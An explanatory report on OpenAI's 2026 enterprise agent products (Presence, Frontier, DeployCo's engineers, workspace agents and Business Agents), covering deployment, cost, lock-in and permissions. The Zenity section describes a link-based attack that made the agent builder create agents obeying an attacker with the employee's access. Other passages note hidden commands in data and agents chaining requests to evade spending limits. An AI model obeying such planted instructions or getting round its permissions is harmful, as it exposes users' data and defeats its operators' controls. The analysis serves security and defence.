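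| Japan | AI promotion law of 2025 | The law sets national policy and contains no penalties for companies |
| Australia | Ban on misleading conduct in financial services | IAG can be liable for a misleading answer even if nobody intended it |
| Australia | Licence conditions for handling insurance claims, since 2022 | IAG must handle claims "efficiently, honestly and fairly" |
| Australia | Privacy Act amendment, from 10 December 2026 | A company's privacy policy must disclose the kinds of significant decisions that software makes, or substantially helps to make, with personal information |

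The last rule could cover an agent that only collects the facts of a claim, if staff rely on its record to decide whether to pay. The rule takes effect three weeks before the end of the period in which IAG planned to begin using Presence.

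## The OpenAI Deployment Company: who installs the agents

Presence comes with engineers because much of the work can't be done in advance. Ana Ruiz's broadband company needs an agent that connects to its own billing system and follows its own refund rules, and OpenAI can't know either until someone studies them. This is the job of a forward deployed engineer (FDE), who works for the supplier inside the customer's organisation to build and launch a system. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* points out that Palantir, a data software company, has long worked this way.

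### The six steps of a deployment

OpenAI lists six steps in its help article. Its own FDEs, "select deployment partners" or both work through them with the customer, but the article doesn't say who does which part. At the broadband company, the work might divide like this:

| Step | Supplier's engineers | Broadband company's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the outcomes, success criteria and first workflows | Study call records and suggest which requests suit an agent | Managers choose billing disputes and set the targets |
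| 2. Connect systems and encode policies, permissions and escalation paths | Build the tools that read invoices and request refunds | Billing staff explain the rules; IT staff give the agent an account with limited rights |
| 3. Complete the security, privacy and legal review | Document what the agent can reach and what it records | Security staff and lawyers decide whether to accept that |
| 4. Run simulations, evaluations and acceptance tests | Build the staged calls and the graders | Experienced staff supply hard cases and decide whether the agent passes |
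| 5. Stage the rollout and monitor the results | Watch for faults and fix them | Managers keep enough people on the phones to take handoffs |
| 6. Review the evidence and make tested improvements | Investigate failures with Codex | Staff approve or reject each change |

The success criteria in step 1 need careful wording, because a resolution rate can include callers who gave up. The broadband company could count a call as resolved only if the customer doesn't call back within seven days, and cap wrong refunds at, say, one in 1,000.

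Step 2 probably takes the engineers longest. An old billing system may have screens for staff but no way for other software to send it requests. Some rules may also be unwritten. For example, billing staff may always waive the late fee for customers who have just moved house. An agent given only the written policy will charge the fee, but an engineer who sits with the staff for a week may notice the exception.

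The acceptance tests in step 4 are the customer's formal check that the system works as agreed. OpenAI describes similar work for the tractor maker John Deere on its page about forward deployed engineering. OpenAI's engineers reviewed hundreds of real examples with farming experts and built custom accuracy tests for a system that advises farmers during planting.

Step 6 continues for as long as a company keeps the agent. When the broadband company changes its refund policy in September, someone has to update the agent and test it again. OpenAI says that it and selected systems integrators "can continue to support" a deployment as it expands. A company that doesn't learn to do step 6 itself will keep needing that support.

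### The company OpenAI set up to supply engineers

The OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, began in May 2026 with more than $4 billion of investment. OpenAI has a majority stake in the company and controls it. The other 19 partners, led by the private equity firm TPG, are investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators, which connect new software to a company's existing systems.

OpenAI says the investment and consulting partners "sponsor more than 2,000 businesses". That gives DeployCo a ready list of prospects, because a private equity firm can encourage the companies it owns to become customers.

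A typical DeployCo project starts with a study of where AI would help the customer most. The customer's leaders then help choose a few workflows, and FDEs build systems for those workflows inside the organisation. This is broader than a Presence deployment, which starts with one defined job. OpenAI says on its forward deployed engineering page that its teams build a custom system first and later turn recurring patterns into products. Presence, which grew out of OpenAI's earlier deployments, may have started that way.

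The financing puts pressure on DeployCo to earn money. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) reports that the investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits. On $4 billion, 17.5% is $700 million. Axios doesn't say whether that is a yearly figure or who guarantees it. The investors have given up some possible gains to reduce their risk, and presumably OpenAI has taken on that risk.

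#### Tomoro and Northslope

OpenAI agreed to buy Tomoro, a British AI consulting firm, on the day it launched DeployCo. Tomoro had about 150 engineers and deployment specialists and had worked for Tesco, Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. The purchase appears to have closed, since Slaughter and May, the law firm that advised OpenAI on British regulatory matters, writes in the past tense that the acquisition "brought" those people into DeployCo.

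In July, DeployCo agreed to make its second purchase, Northslope, an applied AI firm whose founders came from Palantir, for an undisclosed price. In *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, Dina (2026) presents the deal as a bet that helping businesses use AI will matter more than better models. The sale still needed regulators' approval, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that it closed. With Northslope, DeployCo would have "hundreds" of FDEs, according to Axios.

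DeployCo had barely started work when OpenAI launched Presence. 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from the end of July, when DeployCo was still choosing its first customers and planned to give priority to companies that had long worked with OpenAI. OpenAI also planned to lend it some in-house FDEs, which would help DeployCo grow but leave fewer engineers for OpenAI's other projects.

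### The consulting firms

In February 2026, OpenAI had already announced multi-year partnerships, called Frontier Alliances, with four consulting firms. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI partners with McKinsey, BCG, Accenture, and Capgemini*, describes the partnerships as part of OpenAI's "fight to dominate the enterprise AI market". The firms' first task was to help customers adopt OpenAI's Frontier platform.

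According to OpenAI's *Introducing Frontier Alliances* (2026), McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) help a customer's leaders decide where to use agents and how to reorganise work around them. Accenture and Capgemini also advise on strategy, and they connect the software to the customer's systems and data. At the broadband company, BCG might recommend moving billing staff to fraud cases once an agent handles the simple refunds, while Accenture might build the link to the billing system. All four firms promised to set up OpenAI-certified teams to work alongside OpenAI's FDEs.

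It is hard to tell how much the status means. Forrester's *IBM Validates OpenAI’s Push-Pull-Partner Enterprise Strategy* calls it "vaguely defined". In June, OpenAI (2026) added a broader scheme, the OpenAI Partner Network, with $150 million of funding and three tiers. BCG reached the highest tier in July, five days after the Presence launch (BCG, 2026).

These ties matter to a client who wants independent advice. A partner's tier depends partly on its sales performance. McKinsey and Capgemini have also invested in DeployCo, and so has Bain & Company, another consultancy. A company asking one of these firms whether to choose Presence or a competitor should find out what the firm gains from each answer.

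### Which of them install Presence

OpenAI says in its launch announcement that its forward deployed engineers and "select global systems integrators" lead deployments, and it refers to "select global partners" on its product page. It doesn't name any of these outside firms in either place.

Accenture is the most likely candidate. In CRN's *OpenAI Seeks ‘Both Large And Small’ Partners*, Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partner programme, gave it as an example of a large global systems integrator and described McKinsey, BCG and Bain as advisory firms. Capgemini does similar integration work. But Kapase was talking about OpenAI's partners in general, and OpenAI's public documents on Presence mention neither Accenture nor Capgemini.

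They don't mention DeployCo either. "OpenAI Forward Deployed Engineers" could mean OpenAI's in-house team, DeployCo's staff or both. OpenAI promises customers "a unified experience" whichever team they work with, so it may not consider the difference important.

A buyer should still find out who employs the engineers. Suppose an engineer builds a refund tool that sometimes issues the same refund twice. If the engineer works for OpenAI, the broadband company may have only one supplier to deal with. If the engineer works for an integrator, OpenAI could blame the tool and the integrator could blame the model, unless the contracts specify who must fix the fault and cover the loss.

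### Why capacity is limited

OpenAI makes access to Presence depend on "available delivery capacity" because adding each customer takes people as well as computers. A company that sells software by sign-up can add many customers overnight if it has enough computers.

Colin Jarvis, who leads OpenAI's in-house FDE programme, says that a team usually has one to five FDEs and that projects last from months to years, according to 赵. With those ranges, a rough formula gives the number of projects that a group of engineers can finish in a year:

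projects per year = (engineers / engineers per team) × (12 / months per project)

Suppose there are 300 engineers. In teams of three on six-month projects, they could finish 200 projects a year. In teams of five on 18-month projects, they could finish only 40. At those rates, one project for each of the 2,000 businesses that DeployCo's partners sponsor would take between 10 and 50 years, and only some of the projects would involve Presence.

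OpenAI can hire more forward deployed engineers (FDEs), but this is slow because other AI companies want the same people. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google turn to deployment engineers as AI focus shifts* (Liang, 2026) describes a race to recruit them. Buying firms such as Tomoro is quicker, but brings in only a few hundred people at a time.

The second way is to use partners. OpenAI aims to have 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026, about a thousand times the size of the hypothetical engineering team above. Few are likely to be substitutes for an FDE. Even the whole $150 million would cover only $500 of training for each consultant. OpenAI's pilot of "Forward Deployed Experts" is more relevant because it teaches selected staff from partner firms the methods of OpenAI's own FDEs. OpenAI doesn't say how many people are in the pilot.

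OpenAI can also shorten each project. If the tenth billing agent can reuse the connections and tests from the first nine, three engineers might need two months instead of six, and the same 300 people could finish 600 projects a year. This is the most promising of the three options because it also improves the product. If projects become short enough, customers could install simple agents themselves. OpenAI says Presence is "not yet" self-serve, which suggests that it has this in mind.

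#### What a deployment might cost

OpenAI doesn't publish prices for Presence, so buyers can't tell from its public documents whether they would pay for the engineers separately or as part of the subscription.

The labour alone could be expensive. Suppose an FDE costs $300,000 a year, including overheads. Three of them working for six months would cost $450,000. If the broadband company's agent settles 7,500 of its 10,000 monthly billing calls and saves $4 on each, the company saves $30,000 a month and recovers the cost of the engineers in 15 months. A company with ten times as many calls would recover it in six weeks. Neither estimate includes the subscription or the customer's own staff time.

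The engineers cost about the same however many calls the agent handles, which helps explain why OpenAI wants customers with "high scale, repeatable workflows". A regional broadband company might do better with a simpler product, even if the Presence agent would handle its calls well.

### Whether companies need the engineers

OpenAI argues that models no longer hold companies back. In February it said the limit was "how agents are built and run", and in June it made the same case for its Partner Network. DeployCo's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, who previously led OpenAI's FDEs, says the gap between what models can do and how people use them has never been wider. TPG partner Peter McGoohan expects the market for AI services to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. All of them would gain from selling more installation work, but companies like the broadband provider do have missing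 connections and unwritten rules.

The best example is a credit-risk tool at BBVA. The bank's own team had worked on it for months before an OpenAI engineer suggested a different design, in which some agents check the output of others. Accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%, according to Fran Martínez López, who leads changes to the bank's risk management. BBVA is an investor in DeployCo, and the published account doesn't explain how the bank measured accuracy. Still, the gain suggests that an experienced engineer can be worth the money. At 80% accuracy, the tool would still be wrong one time in five, far too often for an agent that issues refunds without approval.

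OpenAI also overstates its argument. When Sierra launched its banking test, the best model failed most tasks even with the right documents. Models have improved since, but engineers can't fix every failure by connecting another system or clarifying a policy.

Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, doubts that AI companies can do the whole job. He accepts that they have the technical skill but says they lack access to boards and senior executives, and can't advise in depth on reorganising a business. OpenAI replies that it often discusses AI strategy with boards, but its decision to fund a network of consultants suggests it partly agrees with him. The objection is fairly weak for a billing agent, because the head of billing can answer most of the questions. It matters more if a customer plans to cut or retrain half of its support staff.

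#### Dependence on OpenAI

Buyers also have to consider how easily they could leave. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook* describes DeployCo's work inside customers' operations as a way to build a moat, an advantage competitors find hard to overcome. Axios also mentions customers' concerns about AI spending, intellectual property and security.

If the broadband company wanted to replace Presence after two years, it could reuse its written refund rules with any supplier's agent, and perhaps the connection to its billing system too. But the engineers would have written the agent's instructions for OpenAI's models, and the simulations and graders may run only inside Presence. If the engineers had also left few notes, the company might have to pay for much of steps 2 and 4 again. OpenAI could then raise its price by almost the cost of that work before it became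 worthwhile for the company to leave.

The company has the most power to prevent this before it signs. It can ask to own the connection code and to receive the policies, test cases and expected results in a form that other software can read. It could then give a competitor's agent the same 300 staged calls and compare the results, which would also help it negotiate with OpenAI if it decided to stay. At least one of its own employees should work with the engineers from the first week, so someone still understands the agent after the engineers leave.

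## Frontier: OpenAI's platform for managing many agents

A company that likes its billing agent will probably want more agents, perhaps from several suppliers, and someone will have to keep track of them. OpenAI sells a separate product for this. Frontier, launched on 5 February 2026, is a platform on which a company can build, run and manage many AI agents, including ones that OpenAI didn't make. (OpenAI also uses "frontier" for the most advanced AI models, which is a different meaning.)

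Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business at the launch, had previously headed the delivery company Instacart. She said her teams there spent months connecting each AI tool they chose, and the tools still couldn't share information (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises*).

### The layers of the platform

In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2026) divides Frontier into layers. The lowest is business context, which connects data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications so that every agent can use the same information. OpenAI calls this a "semantic layer", a shared account of what the data in different systems means.

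For example, Ana Ruiz returned her rented modem in January, but the broadband company charged her until May. The billing system may have listed the rental as active because the charges continued, while the warehouse system listed the modem as returned. With a semantic layer, the company could record once that returning a modem ends the rental, and every agent could apply that rule.

A shared layer can also reduce the number of connections a company has to build. If 12 agents each need the same five systems and engineers build each agent separately, the company needs 60 connections. If every agent and every system connects once to a common layer, it needs 17. For a single agent, the count rises from five to six, so a company that only wants help with its billing line saves none. With or without the layer, someone still has to decide what each agent may do in each system.

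The next layer is agent execution, the environment where agents work with files, run code and use tools. It can run on the customer's computers, in the customer's cloud or on OpenAI's servers. A worker creates an agent by describing its task in a chat box and then connecting the applications it needs, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces Frontier agent management platform and new GPT-5.3-Codex model* (2026).

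Frontier agents also build "memories" from past interactions. In Presence, Codex proposes a change and a person approves it, but OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone reviews what a Frontier agent remembers. If a supervisor once made an exception for a customer who missed the refund deadline, an agent that remembers the case might start making the same exception for everyone who misses it.

The third layer is evaluation and optimisation. Dashboards show how often agents succeed, how accurate they are and how quickly they respond, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches centralized agent platform*. OpenAI applies security controls across all three layers, giving each agent its own identity and permissions.

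Much of this was unfinished at the launch. TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said Frontier wasn't yet a generally available packaged product. It combined existing products, such as ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's tools for building agents, with forward deployed engineers who would connect those products to each customer's systems. The first customers were therefore buying a lot of custom engineering.

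### Agents from other suppliers

OpenAI says Frontier works with a customer's own agents, OpenAI's agents and those of other suppliers. Sierra and Decagon, which sell customer service agents, were among its first partners.

According to TechTarget, the only specific standard OpenAI named at the launch for connecting all this was the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI agents to tools and data. An outside agent could use it to ask for Ruiz's invoices, and software in front of the billing system could check the agent's permissions, return the invoices and log the request. That log wouldn't show what the agent then told Ruiz. To see that, the broadband company would need the supplier to share its record of the conversation.

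VentureBeat reported that OpenAI hadn't settled whether customers could use other companies' models to build agents on Frontier. Amazon's competing platform, Bedrock AgentCore, already offered a choice of models. Tatyana Mamut, who runs the agent-monitoring company Wayfound, told VentureBeat that businesses don't want to commit to one supplier while AI is changing so fast. Her company benefits if they don't, but the concern is reasonable. A company might find Frontier very hard to replace, even if it could easily replace any one agent, because every agent would depend on Frontier's shared context.

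Some of the software companies whose systems Frontier needs to access also have reason to be wary of it. Salesforce sells its own agents and charges per employee for access to customer records. Goldman points out that those fees are harder to justify if a Frontier agent does the work without anyone logging in. Simo said Frontier was meant to support such companies and could help them sell to large customers.

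### One customer issue in both products

In February, OpenAI gave the example of a Frontier agent that resolves a customer issue from start to finish. It collects information from the customer records, checks company policy, files the update and escalates only when needed. In July, OpenAI described a Presence agent doing almost the same thing with a billing issue. In this example, the agent also works out what the customer wants and verifies who they are, two steps that matter in a live conversation.

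With Presence, Ruiz's case begins when she calls, and by then the company owes her $190. The agent should have access only to her account, so it can't check whether other customers have the same problem.

With Frontier, the case could begin in January, when the warehouse receives the modem. One agent could notice that the rental charges haven't stopped and pass the case to a billing agent, which would end the rental before Ruiz lost any money. An agent could also look for similar cases. If 400 customers had returned modems and were still paying $38 a month, the company would be overcharging them by a total of $15,200 a month. Finding them requires access to far more records than a Presence billing agent should have, so a mistake or an attack could expose more data.

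OpenAI's documents support this general comparison:

| | Frontier | Presence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A common base for many agents across a company | A managed product for one defined job |
| Where people meet the agent | ChatGPT, business applications and other interfaces | Live voice or chat |
| Whose agents it covers | The customer's, OpenAI's and other suppliers' | Agents built with Presence on OpenAI's models |
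| Who builds them | The customer's staff, OpenAI's engineers or other suppliers | OpenAI's engineers or selected partners, with the customer |
| How they improve | Evaluation and memories | Evaluation and Codex proposals that staff approve |

Frontier and Presence overlap. OpenAI's Frontier product page lists customer support and procurement as uses, and both also appear on the Presence page. The Frontier page also describes an unnamed communications customer that uses AI to speed up its call centres. A company can extend Presence to a second job while keeping the same policies and escalation rules. A buyer with one busy phone line has a clear reason to start with Presence, but one that wants ten agents, two of which answer the phone, could reasonably ask OpenAI about either product.

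### Limiting access by job or by identity

Both products are meant to give an agent only the access it needs. Presence bases that access on the agent's job, while Frontier uses the agent's identity, which works much like an employee's login. The company attaches permissions to that identity, and OpenAI says they can limit access to "exactly what each task requires". The same access management system covers employees and agents.

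Separate identities are especially useful when a company has many agents. If 12 agents share one account in the billing system, staff may be able to see in the log that a $190 payout came from that account, but not which agent requested it. Blocking the account would stop all 12. If each agent has its own identity, staff can find the faulty one and block only that agent.

However, an agent's identity doesn't determine whose records it may open. Ruiz is a customer, so she has no login in the system that covers employees and agents. A billing agent may have permission to read invoices, but without another check it could read every customer's. The broadband company still needs the one-time code to verify the caller, and a billing tool that returns only that caller's account.

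Agents that work together can also get around their individual limits. Suppose the billing agent can refund $50 without approval, while an agent that persuades customers not to cancel can give them up to $500. If the billing agent can ask the second agent to pay Ruiz her $190, the $50 limit no longer protects the company. The billing system would need to check which agent started the request as well as which one sent it. OpenAI says Frontier agents can communicate and work in parallel, but its announcement and product page don't explain whose permissions apply when one agent acts for another.

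A company can use both methods by giving its Presence agent a separate account with narrow permissions. In its help article on Presence, OpenAI doesn't say whether each agent gets its own identity.

### Whether Presence runs on Frontier

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly how Presence and Frontier connect. Its launch announcement, product page and help article for Presence don't mention Frontier, though the help article does compare Presence with workspace agents, which customers create in ChatGPT. The Frontier product page didn't mention Presence on 19 November 2026.

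Presence agents might count as the "OpenAI agents" in OpenAI's diagram of Frontier. The two products share several ideas, forward deployed engineers work on both, and BBVA has tried both. But all of this could also be true if OpenAI had built them as separate systems.

Whether Presence runs on Frontier would affect what a customer pays for. If it does, the broadband company might be able to reuse its billing connection for other agents and see every agent's actions in one log. If it doesn't, engineers may have to connect the billing system twice, and IT staff may have to check two logs. The company should ask to see a Presence agent working inside Frontier before buying both.

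### The first adopters and their results

HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber were among the first to adopt Frontier. OpenAI said dozens of other customers, including BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile, had piloted its approach.

The announcement included impressive results, all reported by OpenAI and none with a customer's name:

- A manufacturer cut production optimisation work from six weeks to one day.
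- An investment company gave its salespeople over 90% more time with customers.
- An energy producer raised output by up to 5%, adding more than $1 billion in revenue.
- Engineers who had spent about four hours finding the cause of each failed hardware test could do it in a few minutes.

The first three come from OpenAI's work with businesses over "the past few years", so they can't be results of a platform that had just launched. TechTarget reports that OpenAI wanted the first six Frontier customers to achieve similar outcomes. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) attributes the 90% figure to a firm "using the technology", which makes it sound like a result of Frontier.

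The figures are also easy to misread. A salesperson who spent 10 hours a week with customers and gained 90% more time with them would now spend 19 hours, a gain of nine hours rather than 90% of the week. Axios also reports that a technology customer saved 1,500 hours a month in product development. That is roughly the working time of ten people, which would be a large saving for a team of 40 but hardly noticeable in a team of 4,000.

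HP is the best-documented customer. It began testing Frontier in February, and on 28 June OpenAI (2026) announced that HP would expand from pilots to wider use. One HP engineer had worked through 122 pull requests, or proposed code changes, across 43 projects within weeks. A security team fixed several bugs in a day and estimated that the work could otherwise have taken up to a month. OpenAI roughly estimates that ChatGPT freed 82 hours of the security team's time each week, about the hours of two full-time employees.

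OpenAI credits these gains to its models and ChatGPT, which HP could have used without Frontier. It describes most of Frontier's contribution as still to come, saying the platform "will play a critical role in the next phase", when HP has more agents to manage. The HP results are therefore decent evidence that OpenAI's tools help programmers and security staff, but almost no evidence about whether a common platform makes many agents easier to control.

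HP's plans for Frontier overlap with what Presence does. According to *HP Taps OpenAI Frontier to Scale Enterprise AI Across Customer Experience* (Willing, 2026), HP wants Frontier to support self-service for customers and business partners in its online store and partner portal, and by chat and voice. More than 100,000 partners use the portal. OpenAI launched Presence less than four weeks after the HP announcement, but hasn't said whether HP will use Presence for the voice and chat agents.

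### Frontier since February

OpenAI initially offered Frontier to "a limited set of customers" and promised broader availability over the next few months. In April, its chief revenue officer made Frontier central to the company's business strategy. *The next phase of enterprise AI* (Dresser, 2026) called it the layer "governing all of a company's agents" and named Oracle, State Farm and Uber as users, but gave no results. At the end of June, nearly five months after the launch, CIO Dive reported that HP would be one of the first businesses to adopt the platform at scale, so large deployments were still rare.

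That pace fits a warning from Mark Beccue, an analyst at the research firm Omdia. He told TechTarget in February that competitors already had the contracts and trust that large companies look for. "It takes years," he said. Frontier's dependence on engineers is another likely reason for the pace.

Later in February, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Under the deal, its cloud business, AWS, became the exclusive cloud distributor of Frontier, CIO Dive reports. The two companies also planned a service that would let agents keep track of earlier work. By April they had renamed this service Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* reports that the service opened as a limited preview.

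On 19 November 2026, Frontier still had its original name and the same basic layers. The engineers now came from the OpenAI Deployment Company through the Enterprise Frontier Program. The product page listed no price and didn't describe Frontier as generally available. On that page, OpenAI promised "billion-dollar impact" and cited an unnamed manufacturer that used AI to "optimize $1B+" of capital spending, which is the size of the budget rather than the amount saved.

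In September, OpenAI gave developers another way to run agents by launching the Agents API, a managed service whose agents can use tools, save their work and run for days. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) says a developer can create an agent with a single request from their own software. The service partly overlaps with Frontier's execution layer, so a company with capable programmers may want Frontier mainly for the shared business context and for control over agents from different suppliers. OpenAI has published less evidence for these two parts of Frontier than for the others.

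## Workspace agents and Business Agents: what customers can set up themselves

Presence and Frontier depend on engineers, who are expensive and in short supply. In 2026 OpenAI also released two kinds of agent that a business can set up without engineers. Workspace agents, launched in April, do shared tasks for a company's staff inside ChatGPT and Slack. Business Agents, which entered public testing in November, answer shoppers' questions inside ChatGPT.

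### Building a workspace agent

Suppose the billing manager at Ana Ruiz's broadband company writes a report every Friday on the week's refunds. To automate this, she opens the Agents page in ChatGPT and describes the job. ChatGPT drafts a plan, she corrects it, and ChatGPT builds the agent. She connects the refund spreadsheet, tries the agent on a sample prompt and shares it with her team. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar agent used at OpenAI, which pulls data every Friday, draws charts and writes the summary.

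Workspace agents developed from GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users could already make. They run on Codex in the cloud, so they can write and run code, use connected apps and keep working after the user closes their laptop. A chat message, a Slack post or a schedule can start a run.

A company's other software can also start a run through the API, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* says the software can't retrieve the agent's answer that way. The broadband company therefore couldn't use the API to have a workspace agent reply in the chat window on its website. It could only use it for tasks where the result goes somewhere else, such as filing a ticket or messaging staff.

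The best evidence that ordinary staff can build a useful agent comes from Rippling, a software company that OpenAI quotes as a customer. A sales consultant there built an agent, without help from an engineering team, that researches potential customers, summarises sales calls and posts briefings in Slack. Rippling says this work used to take each salesperson five or six hours a week, but it gives no figure for how often the briefings are wrong.

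Testing is much lighter than for Presence. The builder can preview the agent before publishing it and republish an earlier version if an update causes problems, but the person who wrote the instructions may be the only one who checks them. An agent that gets one report in ten wrong has a 90% chance of passing one preview and a 59% chance of passing all of five. The analytics page won't reveal these errors because it counts runs and users and doesn't track whether answers are correct.

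### Where the agent's access comes from

The builder chooses between two kinds of login for each connected app. With an end-user account, everyone who runs the agent signs in as themselves, so a trainee who can't open the refund spreadsheet can't read it through the agent either. With an agent-owned account, the agent uses one shared login for everyone.

According to OpenAI's security overview, agents in Slack have to use shared logins because Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in. If the billing manager connects the agent with her own account and adds it to a channel of 40 people, everyone in the channel may be able to make changes in her name and see refund records that only she should see. OpenAI recommends using a service account instead, a login that belongs to no individual. For the refund report, that account needs permission to read one spreadsheet.

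By default, the agent asks for a person's approval before any write action, such as sending an email or editing a file. Depending on the app, the builder may be able to change this to "Never ask". A manager might want this for a scheduled report. If the agent finishes at 6 a.m. on Friday and needs approval to post its summary, the report may sit unread until she arrives.

The manager can do that more safely by adding a constraint, a rule that limits what the agent can ask an app to do. She describes the restriction in ordinary language, ChatGPT turns it into a rule, and she reviews the rule before it takes effect. For example, she could allow the agent to email only addresses at the broadband company. A constraint is closer to an enforced limit than to a written instruction, so it should block an email to an outsider even if the model follows a command hidden in the spreadsheet.

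However, constraints don't filter the results an agent receives. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that stops an agent from searching email for the word "confidential". The agent could still receive a confidential message by searching for something else. To keep customers' bank details from the agent, the manager has to leave them out of the account the agent uses.

### What administrators control

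Administrators decide who may run agents, build them, publish them to colleagues and include shared logins when publishing. They can also switch off particular apps or actions for the whole company. At launch, workspace agents were off in ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, until an administrator enabled them.

The permission to publish agents with shared logins deserves the most care. A company could let all 500 employees build agents for themselves but give this publishing permission only to ten people who know how to set up a service account. Everyone else could still share agents that require each user to sign in.

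Enterprise administrators can export a log of each agent's runs, app requests and changes. OpenAI aims to have 99% of events in the log within 30 minutes, so an agent that wrongly emails one customer a minute could send about 30 messages before the first appears in the log. Administrators can suspend a faulty agent, but the log is mainly useful for cleaning up afterwards. An approval step or a constraint can stop the first email from being sent.

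### What workspace agents cost

Workspace agents were free until 6 May 2026 and now use credits each time they run. Companies also pay for their ChatGPT plan. ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller companies, costs $25 a month per standard seat in most countries when billed monthly. Premium seats, which have higher usage limits, cost $125, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business overview*. A billing team of ten would pay $250 a month for standard seats, before any extra credits.

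The number of credits an agent uses depends on how often it runs, how much material it reads and which tools it uses. An agent that writes a report every Friday runs four or five times a month, while one that answers every message in a Slack channel with 200 messages a day would run about 4,400 times over 22 working days. The builder can avoid most of that cost by having the agent reply only when someone mentions it by name. At the end of April, administrators could cap spending for the whole workspace or for a group of staff, but not for a single agent.

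### The flaw that Zenity found

On 23 July 2026, the day after OpenAI launched Presence, the security firm Zenity disclosed a serious flaw in the tool that builds workspace agents. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), an employee who clicked an attacker's link could unknowingly create an agent that followed the attacker's instructions. The agent could use every app the employee had connected to ChatGPT, such as email and cloud storage, without asking for approval. It could also keep running long after the click.

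Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it within four days. Zenity sells security software for AI agents, so it benefits when companies worry about them. It demonstrated the attack in a dozen scenarios of its own and doesn't report that anyone used it against a real company.

The attacker didn't need the employee's password, because the agent inherited the employee's access. How much damage the attacker could do depended on what the employee had connected to the agent. If the billing manager had connected only the refund spreadsheet, the attacker would have got a list of refunds. If she had also connected her email, the attacker could have read her messages and written to colleagues as her.

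Requiring approval by default gave little protection because the attack worked through the agent builder, where approvals can be switched off. A company-wide restriction set by an administrator should be harder to remove this way. OpenAI's fix closed the route that Zenity found, but someone with the right permission can still build and publish an agent that uses their own login. Companies can reduce the risk by connecting fewer apps and keeping staff from lending their accounts to agents.

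Engineers build Presence agents outside this tool, so no one could have used the flaw to create one. A Presence agent that ran on an employee's login would still carry the same risk, which is another reason to give it its own account.

### Business Agents: answering shoppers in ChatGPT

Business Agents are part of a wider service that OpenAI announced on 10 November in *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*. A company claims its profile in ChatGPT, proves that it owns the business and uploads details such as prices and stock. Eligible US companies in e-commerce and online services can then build, test and launch an agent. The main attraction for a shop is the size of ChatGPT's audience, which OpenAI says is 1.2 billion people each week.

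Suppose a shopper asks ChatGPT for a light two-person tent, and the answer mentions an online camping shop. The shopper can open the shop's profile and ask its agent whether a certain tent fits in a 40-litre backpack. According to OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT*, the agent answers from the product and policy information the shop has supplied, under guidelines the shop controls. If the shop listed the tent's weight but not its packed size, the agent should say it doesn't know.

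*OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT, Letting Companies Claim Profiles* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists the uses as answering product questions, comparing features and helping customers choose. Those tasks need a catalogue but no access to anyone's account, so they are much easier than resolving Ruiz's billing dispute.

The agents were still being rolled out to businesses a week after the announcement. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Business Agent*, didn't yet have access to the agent builder but reported that some users were starting to see it.

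#### Disclosure, prices and consent

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents*, the main rules require a Business Agent to say that it is an AI, keep its prices accurate and avoid pressure tactics. It also needs the user's explicit approval for a purchase or for sharing personal data. Shoppers currently pay on the company's own website, so the approval rule for purchases will matter more once agents can take payments, which OpenAI is working on with Visa.

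The price rule depends on the shop's data. If the camping shop raises a tent from $180 to $210 at noon but doesn't update its product feed until midnight, the agent will quote the old price until then, without inventing anything. OpenAI's existing *Commerce policies* forbid merchants from misrepresenting a product's price or availability, hiding fees or using misleading return policies.

Pressure tactics are harder to define. If a shop has two tents left, telling a shopper there are "only two left" is useful, but it's misleading if 50 more arrive tomorrow. A program can compare a quoted price with the product feed, but a person has to judge whether a true statement about stock puts unfair pressure on the shopper.

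#### Who can read the conversations

OpenAI doesn't share users' chats with businesses, including chats with a business's own agent. A business sees totals, such as how often ChatGPT mentions it and how many people click through to its website. It also sees common topics from conversations where ChatGPT cites its site. This information appears only when there is enough activity to protect users' privacy, so a small business may see very little.

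This is good for shoppers' privacy, but it takes away the material that companies use to improve a Presence agent. The camping shop might learn that people often ask about packed size, but it can't read what its agent told them. The safest substitute is to test the agent directly, for example by asking it 50 questions with known answers whenever the catalogue changes.

It could also put the shop at a disadvantage in a dispute like Jake Moffatt's with Air Canada. A shopper who screenshots a promise that she can return a used tent would have evidence, while the shop might have no copy of the conversation.

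#### Agents as advertisements

A business can pay for an ad in ChatGPT that starts a conversation with its agent when a user clicks it. OpenAI began testing the idea in September, when its *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents. Business Agents are otherwise free for now, but an OpenAI vice president, Benji Shomair, didn't rule out charging for them later, according to a Digiday report cited in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Business Profiles and Customer Agents to ChatGPT* (2026).

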